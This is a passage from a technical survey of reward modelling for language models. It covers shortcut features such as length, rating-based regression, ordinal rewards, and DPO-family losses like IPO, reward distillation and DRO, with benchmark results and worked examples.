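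|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard loss | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Standard loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

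GRM helps most when data are scarce and the test is unlike the training set. On both out-of-distribution tests, GRM with 40,000 pairs beats the standard loss with 400,000. The features do need to change somewhat, because training only a new head on a frozen language model gave about 64% on Unified-Feedback at either data size. Label smoothing had no consistent effect. On RewardBench, with 40,000 training pairs, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 64.5 to 61.1.

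GRM also outperformed the standard loss in best-of-n sampling. With 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on 20,000 pairs, selecting from up to 405 responses raised the average gold score by 1.5 with GRM and by 0.5 with the standard loss. GRM takes less compute than an ensemble because developers train only one model, but they have to choose the weight of the text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues did not test reward models above 10 billion parameters.

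When the dataset is very small, developers can also enlarge it artificially. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, start from 1,000 labelled pairs and represent each response by the language model's final vector. They train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses these vectors and reconstructs them, then add noise to the compressed versions and decode them into new vectors. Each new vector keeps the "preferred" or "rejected" label of its original. In best-of-16 tests, reward models trained on the enlarged set did better than models trained on extra pairs that a language model had written and labelled, and producing the new pairs was 18 times faster. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps the original pair's true reward gap, minus an error that grows with the noise and with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Pairs with a small gap are therefore the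 most likely to end up in the wrong order. Every variant of a mislabelled pair also inherits the wrong label.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as length, formatting or flattery, that predicts the labels in a dataset but is not what makes a response good. Unlike a memorised surname, a shortcut also predicts the labels of new pairs from the same source, so testing on held-out pairs from that source does not reveal it, and adding more data of the same kind does not remove it.

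Length is the best-known case. Annotators choose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). A 60% win rate alone would justify a reward gap of only 0.41, but reward models trained on such data learn a strong correlation between length and reward.

RM-Bench tests for this by presenting right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In its Easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 88.9, 71.9 and 42.1, so it does worse than random guessing on the Hard comparisons. Protecting the language model's features does not solve the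 problem, as a GRM model built on Llama 3 8B scores 83.5 on Easy and 48.6 on Hard.

#### Penalising named shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) present a method called PRISM in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. For every response they measure a list of possible shortcuts f₁, f₂ and so on. Simple code computes length and the variety of the vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss is

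L = −log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σⱼ corr(r, fⱼ)²

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. The first term therefore requires a slightly larger gap for pairs with similar shortcut features, which encourages the model to use other differences. The second term penalises any correlation between rewards and shortcut features across a training batch. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are at most 0.1.

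PRISM scores 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for GRM and 84.7 for a standard reward model, all built on Llama 3 8B. On RM-Bench it averages 71.0, just above the 70.1 of a Skywork model of similar size. Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet its accuracy is 90.6 on Easy and only 46.9 on Hard, so style still affects its rewards. One possible reason is that Markdown is not among the listed shortcuts. Another is that the penalty pools responses to different prompts. A reward model can cancel the overall correlation by lowering its scores for prompts that tend to get long answers, while still giving the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

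Developers who use PRISM must name the shortcuts in advance and pay for GPT-4o's ratings of the training responses. The penalty can also remove real information. If longer answers to a type of question are better because they are more complete, an accurate reward should correlate with length. The features GPT-4o rated include helpfulness, which most developers want to reward.

#### Reweighting the training pairs

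Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes how much each training pair counts. They start with a reward model trained in the ordinary way, from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs, and sample many slightly altered copies of its weights that still fit the data well. For each copy they record the loss on every training pair and on the three RM-Bench splits. If the copies that fit a certain pair unusually well also tend to have a lower Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. In symbols, the sensitivity of split i to pair j is

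χᵢⱼ = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss)

The researchers then choose a target d = (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. It asks for a higher loss on Easy, where style helps the model, and a lower loss on the other two. The weight of pair j is

ρⱼ = 1 + α · (χ⁺d)ⱼ

where α sets the strength of the change. The matrix χ⁺, called the pseudo-inverse of χ, gives the smallest overall change in weights that would shift the losses in the target direction, assuming that they respond in proportion. Pairs that help with the target get weights above 1, and pairs that work against it get weights below 1. About 5% of the weights come out negative. For those pairs the researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses and use the weight without its minus sign, which they describe as a heuristic. Finally, they train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

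Accuracy on Hard rose 14.2 points, from 42.4 to 56.6, but accuracy on Easy fell 14.0 points and the overall RM-Bench score did not improve. The score on RewardBench 2 fell 1.4 points. The reward model relied less on style without becoming better at recognising right answers. The gain on Hard is not an independent result, because the researchers defined the target using the RM-Bench losses and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

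The weights do make side effects traceable. Accuracy fell by 44 points on Easy comparisons where the right response answers a harmless question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the wrong one refuses. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them, apparently because they looked like evidence that longer responses are better. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the drop to 13 points and preserved the gain on Hard. A finer target, with separate losses for five subject areas, nearly eliminated the drop and still gained 10.2 points on Hard, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

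Computing the sensitivities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new target requires another training run. The weights can be reused within a model family. Those from the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. SteerRM, a 2026 method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, needs no retraining and gained up to 10.3 points on Hard in its main configuration.

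Better data has helped more than any of these corrections. Skywork's earlier reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 49.3 on Hard. Its successor, built on the same base model and trained on the 26 million curated pairs of Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 86.5 on Hard and 97.0 on Easy.

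## Regression on ratings of single responses

A single comparison label puts no limit on the best-fitting reward gap. A rating does, because it gives the reward itself a target. If an annotator rates a response 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a regression reward model learns to output 3, and an output of 4 is as wrong as an output of 2. The loss for a response with ratings on K attributes is the mean squared error

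L = (1/K) · Σₖ (rₖ(x,y) − sₖ)²

where sₖ is the rating for attribute k, such as helpfulness, and rₖ(x,y) is the model's prediction. The network is the same as for comparisons, except that the final layer outputs K numbers. If a response has no rating for some attribute, the loss can skip it, an approach that *Diffusion Reward Models* uses for partly labelled data.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained such models on human ratings of about 20,000 responses, two for each prompt. The annotators scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

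### What an absolute scale adds

Unlike comparisons, ratings do not leave an arbitrary offset in the reward for each prompt. If an answer about wine stains scores 4 and an answer about Australian history scores 2, the first is the better answer to its question, provided that the raters applied the scale to both in the same way. Developers can therefore keep every demonstration that scores above 3 and discard the rest. With a Bradley-Terry model, they can only keep the best of several answers to each prompt, even if all of them are bad. In the follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that their best comparison-trained model gave benchmark responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

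Regression with squared error also recovers the average value of a response, which comparisons cannot reliably do. In the earlier example of the slow website, the Bradley-Terry fit ranked the checklist above the technical diagnosis, even though the diagnosis had the higher average value. If everyone had rated the answers on a shared scale from 0 to 10, regression would have put the diagnosis first, because the mean rating minimizes squared error. But the mean hides disagreement, so a response that half the raters score 0 and half score 4 gets the same target as one that everyone scores 2.

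Scoring attributes separately lets developers see why a response scored well or badly. HelpSteer2 also argues that a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to treat length as quality. Its results don't settle this, because the correlation between helpfulness and response length in its data was only 0.08.

### Raters who use the scale alike

Suppose Ann rates everything two grades lower than Ben, and both think response A is better than response B. If Ann gives A a 2 and Ben gives B a 3, the reward model learns the wrong order, although either of them would have picked A in a comparison. When responses are assigned to raters at random, such offsets average out over many ratings. But if Ann rates all the coding answers, the reward model learns to score coding answers too low.

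To reduce this problem in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each response and added two more when the first three disagreed strongly. Agreement about helpfulness (where 1 is perfect) started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings, and to 0.79 after they dropped the 10% of samples that were still contested. By then they had discarded about half of all the annotations, and agreement about coherence was still only 0.43.

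The extra annotation seems to have helped. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1 on RewardBench after training on the older HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response, and 88.8 after training on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 also has responses from stronger models, so annotation explains only part of the difference. Its annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other so that the scores would reflect the difference between them, which makes the ratings partly comparisons.

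The same pattern appears outside language models. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five experts rate and compare the same paintings, and the comparisons gave more consistent rankings on all four measures. The test slightly favoured comparisons, since each expert's ranking pooled many of them, while a rating was one judgement on a five-grade scale. The paper's method takes the order from the comparisons and sets the scale using the ratings on which the experts agreed.

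### When two responses both get a 3

Suppose three annotators rate two answers to the question about red wine on a cotton shirt. A is "Blot it, rinse in cold water, then wash with detergent", and B is "Rinse it in cold water and wash it". All three think A deserves a 3.4 and B a 2.8, but they can only give whole grades, so they give both answers a 3. The regression model's target is then 3 for each answer, so the best fit scores them equally and best-of-n sampling doesn't favor A over B.

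If the same annotators compare the answers, all three choose A, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes A's reward further above the other answer's. A policy trained on that reward learns to favour A, whereas the regression reward model gives both answers the same reward. Extra raters help only if their grades differ. For example, if one of the three had given A a 4, its mean would have risen to 3.33.

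In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), a theoretical analysis of raters whose cut-offs between grades are unknown, concludes that producing a fine-grained ranking takes considerably fewer comparisons than ratings.

But a preference between two responses rated 3 may not reflect a meaningful difference in quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparisons amplify unimportant differences in tone and style. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had to choose one response, and their guidelines required the shorter one if nothing else separated the two. Some of the slight preferences may therefore reflect that rule instead of a judgement about quality.

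*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons independently and found that the two disagreed for about 60% of pairs. Most of the disagreement involves ties. With human annotators, 45% of pairs were tied in one format but not the other, and the higher-rated response lost the comparison in only 14%. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed on it 66% of the time. Changing the annotator seems to matter about as much as changing the format, since people's comparisons matched other people's 63% of the time, with a tie against a win counted as half a match.

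How good a reward model looks also depends on whether evaluators rate responses or compare them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 33.9% without selection to 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the responses instead, selection raised the win rate by about 5 points with the ratings model and about 4 with the comparison model, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared.

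### A matched comparison

Rating datasets and preference datasets usually contain different prompts and responses, so comparing the two methods also means comparing different data. Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer2-Preference to avoid this problem. Annotators rated both responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, then compared them. The researchers removed contested pairs, which left 6,766 for training. All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

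The reward model trained by regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The table gives the scores for models trained with each of the three comparison losses, starting from either the base model or the helpfulness regression model.

| Loss | From the base model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
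| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The researchers then took the change in weights between the regression model and the best scaled model and extended it further in the same direction. This brought the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024.

Most of these differences are too small to trust. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of test pairs alone. Regression at 93.0 and the scaled loss at 92.7 are therefore indistinguishable, and Wang and colleagues treat them as equal. The 1.5-point gap between regression and the standard loss is harder to explain by chance. But the researchers tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported result. They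 also tuned the five attribute weights on RewardBench and tried nearly 30 extrapolation factors for a gain of 0.4. Finally, 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark's, and retraining without them lowered the score of 93.7 to 93.3.

The datasets don't match exactly either. The regression models learned from HelpSteer2's ratings on about 10,000 prompts, since a rating is useful even when neither response to a prompt is clearly better. The comparison models had only the 6,766 pairs with a clear winner.

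Two further tests examined why training on ratings first and comparisons second might help. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real preferences with pairs derived from the ratings, the second stage added nothing (92.9). This suggests that the annotators' preferences contain information that their ratings lack, although the difference from 93.7 is again under a point. Reversing the order gave 92.2. A comparison-trained model starts with rewards far outside the range from 0 to 4, so regression has to undo much of what it learned. They also saw the comparison models overfit after one epoch, while they trained the regression models for two, which is consistent with finite targets limiting overfitting.

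*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains both kinds of output together and offers a proof that each helps the other. Reducing the squared error of the scores lowers an upper bound on the error in the predicted preference probabilities. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so on average that error is at most half the root mean squared error of the scores. For example, if the root mean squared error is 0.2, the probabilities are off by at most 0.1 on average. However, the proof assumes that the true scores are Bradley-Terry rewards. For ratings, this would require 73% of people to prefer a response rated one grade higher, which the rating procedure does not ensure.

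The NVIDIA researchers dropped the ratings for their next dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons with preference strengths and trained on them using the scaled loss, with no regression stage. They also stopped using RewardBench, partly because it was nearly saturated and partly because a model could guess some of its labels from formatting, since right and wrong answers to the mathematics prompts presented their results differently.

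On RM-Bench, which replaced RewardBench in this evaluation, the model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored only 70.7 overall and 48.0 on the Hard comparisons. A newer base model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 77.3 with the old preference data and the scaled loss alone. It scored 78.5 with all the new data and 82.4 with only the multilingual part. These figures show that the choice of base model and data can change scores by much more than the fractions of a point that separated the losses on RewardBench. They do not show that the regression stage was useless, because the base model changed along with the method.

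### Turning several attributes into one reward

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need a single number, so developers have to decide how much each attribute counts. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used

r = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. Suppose two coherent responses (4 out of 4) score 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, and 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness. Their rewards are 6.95 and 6.80, so the more correct one wins. Swapping the first two weights would reverse the result. The data say little about which choice is right, because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 and pairs that set them against each other are rare.

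Another option is to fit the weights to preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the attribute scores fixed. *REMOR* (2025) does this for a reward for AI-written peer reviews. Some weights came out negative, which would have penalised reviews for qualities that are supposed to be good, so the final version allows only positive weights. Negative weights can easily arise when attributes overlap, because one weight can offset another.

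Fixed weights also treat a tax question and a request for a poem alike. ArmoRM, the reward model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), makes the weights depend on the prompt:

r(x,y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · rₖ(x,y)

ArmoRM's developers started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from comparisons. They froze it and fitted a linear layer that predicts ratings from its final vector. This step is ordinary linear regression and runs on a CPU. The ratings cover 19 attributes, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which studies the model's internals. A separate gating network supplies the attributes' weights. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), which uses ArmoRM to choose between rewrites of a text, describes this network as selecting the weights according to the prompt.

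ArmoRM weights the criteria identically for two answers to the same prompt, so it cannot favour one of them by changing the weights. But the combined reward loses some of its absolute meaning, because a 3 may mostly reflect correctness for one prompt and creativity for another.

ArmoRM scored 90.8 on RewardBench in 2024, while the much larger HelpSteer2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 88.8. Part of ArmoRM's lead may come from training on data generated by GPT-4, because GPT-4 also supplied some of the benchmark's labels.

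Developers cannot swap a reward like this for a Bradley-Terry one without adjusting for scale. *reward-lens* found average reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, and of 4 to 10 for a Skywork model trained on comparisons. Since larger rewards act like a smaller β, the two models would need very different values of β. The HelpSteer2 researchers rescaled their combined reward before using it for PPO, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

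### Predicting a distribution over grades

Squared error assumes that grades are evenly spaced, so going from 0 to 1 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4. Ordinal methods assume only that the grades have an order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to graded comparisons. Its method learns from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to "slightly better" or "much better", whereas the margin loss fixes these gaps in advance. Each response still gets a single reward.

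*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. The method prompts the language model for a grade and rescales the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 so that they add up to one, which requires no new output layer. The reward is the average grade under this distribution. Using the most probable grade instead produced many ties and lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points.

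The model can learn these distributions from comparisons alone. The predicted probability of a preference is the chance that a grade drawn for A is higher than a grade drawn for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₛ p_A(s) · P(B's grade is below s)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the preferred response. Suppose A is equally likely to get 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to get 6 or 7. A wins for certain with an 8 and half the time with a 7, so the probability is 75% and the loss is 0.29. The remaining 25% is a tie at 7, which counts against the model. Training therefore pushes preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

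Comparisons alone do not guarantee that a wide distribution reflects uncertainty or disagreement between annotators, although the paper presents it that way. Suppose three of four annotators prefer A to B. The model fits their votes perfectly if B always gets a 5 while A gets a 9 with probability 3/4 and a 1 otherwise. It fits them equally well if A always gets a 5 while B gets a 1 with probability 3/4 and a 9 otherwise. All the uncertainty is in A's grade in the first solution and in B's grade in the second, and A's average grade is 7 in the first and 5 in the second. Which solution the model learns depends on other pairs and on what the base model already associates with the digits.

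To give the grades a fixed meaning, the researchers added labels marking responses as good, normal or bad. The modified loss pushes scores toward 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. They tested it on 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts picked. Without the labels, the model generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and adding the labels moved most scores into the intended ranges.

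The method is accurate, but the distribution itself may not be the main reason. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on about 130,000 pairs scored 91.3 on RewardBench, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss with the same base model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks. In a smaller test on role-play, the new loss beat a Bradley-Terry loss that included a margin by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, depending on the training data. Adding the quality labels, which people had assigned in detail, gained another 1.1 or 2.1 points. On the general data, where an AI did most of the labelling, adding the labels raised accuracy on questions with checkable answers from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered the RewardBench score to 88.9.

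## Rewards implied by a policy trained on the data

Developers can also train a policy directly on preference pairs and compute a reward from its probabilities, without a separate scoring model. Training has in effect rewarded a response if the trained policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy did. The best-known such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

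### From the policy back to the reward

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Normally the reward is known and the policy is the unknown. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead. Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

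The first term is the implicit reward. It is easy to compute, because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. The second term is out of reach, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap, just as any other prompt offset does. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

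L = −log σ(β · h)

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +5 nats for the preferred response and −3 nats for the rejected one. The policy then produces the preferred response about 148 times as often as the reference policy does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as often. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. Their difference of 0.8 gives a preference probability of about 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. Because β is so small, the log-ratios must differ by about 29 nats for the preference probability to reach 95%.

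Each training step pushes the two log-probabilities apart with weight β(1 − σ(gap)), which is β times the weight in an explicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weight.

Rafailov et al. also proved that, under mild conditions, for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by an offset that depends only on the prompt. This offset makes the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses equal to 1, where r is the implicit reward. Because the offset is set by this convention and not by response quality, implicit rewards are no more comparable across prompts than ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards.

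### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

When developers fit a reward model before training the policy, the reward model ends up with a finite gap, and β determines how far the policy moves in response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that DPO loses this protection. If all the labels for a pair agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is for any Bradley-Terry reward model. In DPO the gap is β · h, so h must also be infinite, whatever β is, and the probability of the rejected response goes to zero.

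For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B and that the reference policy produces each half the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the true preferences gives A 80% of the time. But if the dataset has three labels for this pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour A, in which case the DPO optimum gives A every time. Raising β to 100 should keep the policy's probability of giving A almost exactly at 50%, but the DPO optimum still gives A every time.

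Explicit reward models are safer here, somewhat by accident, because developers regularise them or stop training early, which keeps reward gaps finite and the KL penalty effective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial. Developers can stop DPO early too, but then the number of training steps largely determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which β was supposed to control.

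Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. The reward for a response becomes the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the source of the data, which is a version of the Borda count. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The loss for a labelled pair is

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

The target comes from using each pair in both orders. The target for h is 1/β in one order and 0 in the other, so the best fit is halfway between, at 1/(2β), or 5 nats when β = 0.1. In the example with log-ratios of +5 and −3, h is 8, which is above the target, so IPO would bring the two log-ratios closer together, while DPO would keep pushing them apart. For the pair with three unanimous labels, the optimal IPO policy gives A a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 50.1% at β = 100.

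IPO's finite target has drawbacks. With unanimous labels, the implicit reward gap, β · h, is always 0.5. If three of four annotators prefer A, the fitted gap is 0.25. The gap for a unanimous preference is therefore only twice the gap for a 75% one, whereas the Bradley-Terry gaps are infinity and 1.10. Developers also can't use the sigmoid to convert an IPO gap into a preference probability, because a gap of 0.5 would give 62% for a pair on which everyone agreed. Like label smoothing, IPO doesn't account for how many labels a pair has.

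Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO only on bandits with three or four options. When one option had beaten each of the others in their only comparison, DPO converged on always choosing it at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −7.4 and −15.4 give the same loss as +5 and −3, although in the first case the preferred response is about 1,600 times less likely than under the reference policy.

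A toy policy shows how training can end up there. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a bag-of-words policy, which draws every word independently from one distribution. Suppose the policy knows six words and starts with all of them equally likely. The preferred response is "rinse it in cold water" and the rejected one is "rinse it in hot water". They differ in one word, so DPO raises the weight of "cold", lowers the weight of "hot" and leaves the other four weights unchanged. By the time h reaches 8, "cold" makes up 93% of the words drawn, and 70% of the policy's five-word responses are "cold cold cold cold cold". The log-ratio is −7.4 for the preferred response and −15.4 for the rejected one.

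Real language models choose each word in context, so they can make "cold" more likely only where it belongs. But Fisch and colleagues also proved a result that does not depend on the bag of words. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for every response, and each response appears in only one pair. Then the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset. A larger β may slow this shift but does not rule it out.

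The loss can't penalise a bad response that no pair contains. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that theoretical guarantees for DPO therefore require data that cover every policy training might produce, not only the good ones. (Their remedy combines several implicit rewards pessimistically.)

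#### The choice of loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared the logistic loss of DPO with a squared loss like that of IPO by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting policy. Both losses improved the summaries at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed stable. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fell under both losses, but far more under the logistic one. By the end of training, h averaged 73 nats with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss.

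Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by the curvature of the loss. In proving a bound on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the ideal policy for the chosen loss, they show that if the trained policy's expected loss is within ε of the minimum, the mean squared error of the reward gaps is at most 2ε/c, where c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, which they put at 2. The logistic loss flattens as gaps grow. At β = 0.1, an h of 73 is a reward gap of 7.3, where the curvature is 0.00066 and increasing the gap by another point lowers the loss by only about 0.0004. If we treat these curvatures as constant, an excess loss of 0.001 allows a typical error in the gap of about 0.03 with the squared loss and 1.7 with the logistic loss.

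Each loss has its own ideal policy, and the bound does not show that the squared loss has the better one. The squared loss's ideal policy maximises the true reward under a KL penalty only if preference probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model. The bound also gets worse when the dataset covers the ideal policy's responses poorly, and a better loss does not add the missing responses to the dataset.

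In their experiments with the squared loss, dropping the reference policy from the log-ratios made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

### Regressing on an explicit reward

Fisch and colleagues propose to keep the explicit reward model and use it to set the targets for the policy. They first fit the reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy with the loss

L = (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β · h)²

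where h is now the difference between the log-ratios of y₁ and y₂. This is reward distillation. If the reward model scores y₁ higher than y₂ by 0.8, the target for h at β = 0.1 is 8 nats. The target is always finite, and it draws on everything the reward model learned from other pairs. An annotator's slip can therefore end up with a small target, or one with the opposite sign, where DPO would keep widening the gap in the wrong direction.

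The second stage needs no preference labels, so developers can use any pairs of responses. They can compute all the rewards in advance, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. Apart from a factor of two in β, IPO is the special case where the preferred response always has a reward of 1 and the rejected response has a reward of 0.

Fisch and colleagues proved that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal policy for that reward and β. Real datasets cover far fewer responses. For a single pair with a target difference of 8, log-ratios of −7.4 and −15.4 fit as well as +5 and −3. A finite target limits the gap between the two log-ratios, but does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Fisch and colleagues therefore also tested versions with an added penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes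 large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are common under the reference policy.

The experiments used training sets of 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, relabelled by an "oracle" reward model and selected so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, particularly with the added penalty, even though its reward models had learned from the same biased data.

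### Regressing on ratings of single responses

DPO, IPO and distillation all need two responses to each prompt, but users typically give a thumbs up or down to a single one. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, developed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for such data. With only one response, the prompt term β · log Z(x) has nothing to cancel against, so DRO trains a second network, the value function V(x), to estimate it. The loss is

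L = ½ · (r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

where r(x,y) is the rating in the dataset. The policy should make a response more likely if its rating is above V(x) and less likely if it is below.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their ratings are 0 and 2, and β = 1. The correct value is V = log((e⁰ + e²)/2), or 1.43. The log-ratios are then −1.43 and +0.57, so the policy gives the responses 12% and 88% of the time. If V were fixed at 0, the log-ratios would have to be 0 and 2, and the probabilities would have to be 50% and 369%. No policy can have those probabilities, so a wrong value distorts the policy.

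Richemond and colleagues proved that if the dataset covers the same responses as the reference policy, only the correct policy and the correct value function together minimize the loss. The implicit reward plus V(x) predicts the rating itself, so DRO keeps the absolute level that DPO discards, provided raters use the scale consistently.

The DRO experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings. They compared DRO with KTO, an earlier method for single responses that does not learn a separate value for each prompt. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. The comparison favours DRO somewhat, because DRO learned from the numerical ratings while KTO only received whether each rating was above or below the average of its batch. In shorter runs,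 DRO beat the starting policy 76.6% of the time when the policy and value function had separate networks, and 55.5% when they shared one. Both models are small by current standards, and the experiments used only one dataset.

### Implicit rewards as judges of new responses

Once a policy has learned from preferences, developers can use its implicit reward to score responses it did not write. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why these scores tend to be less accurate than those of explicit reward models. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ in that an explicit model computes the reward from the last token's vector, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of all the response's tokens.

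#### Judging without being able to generate

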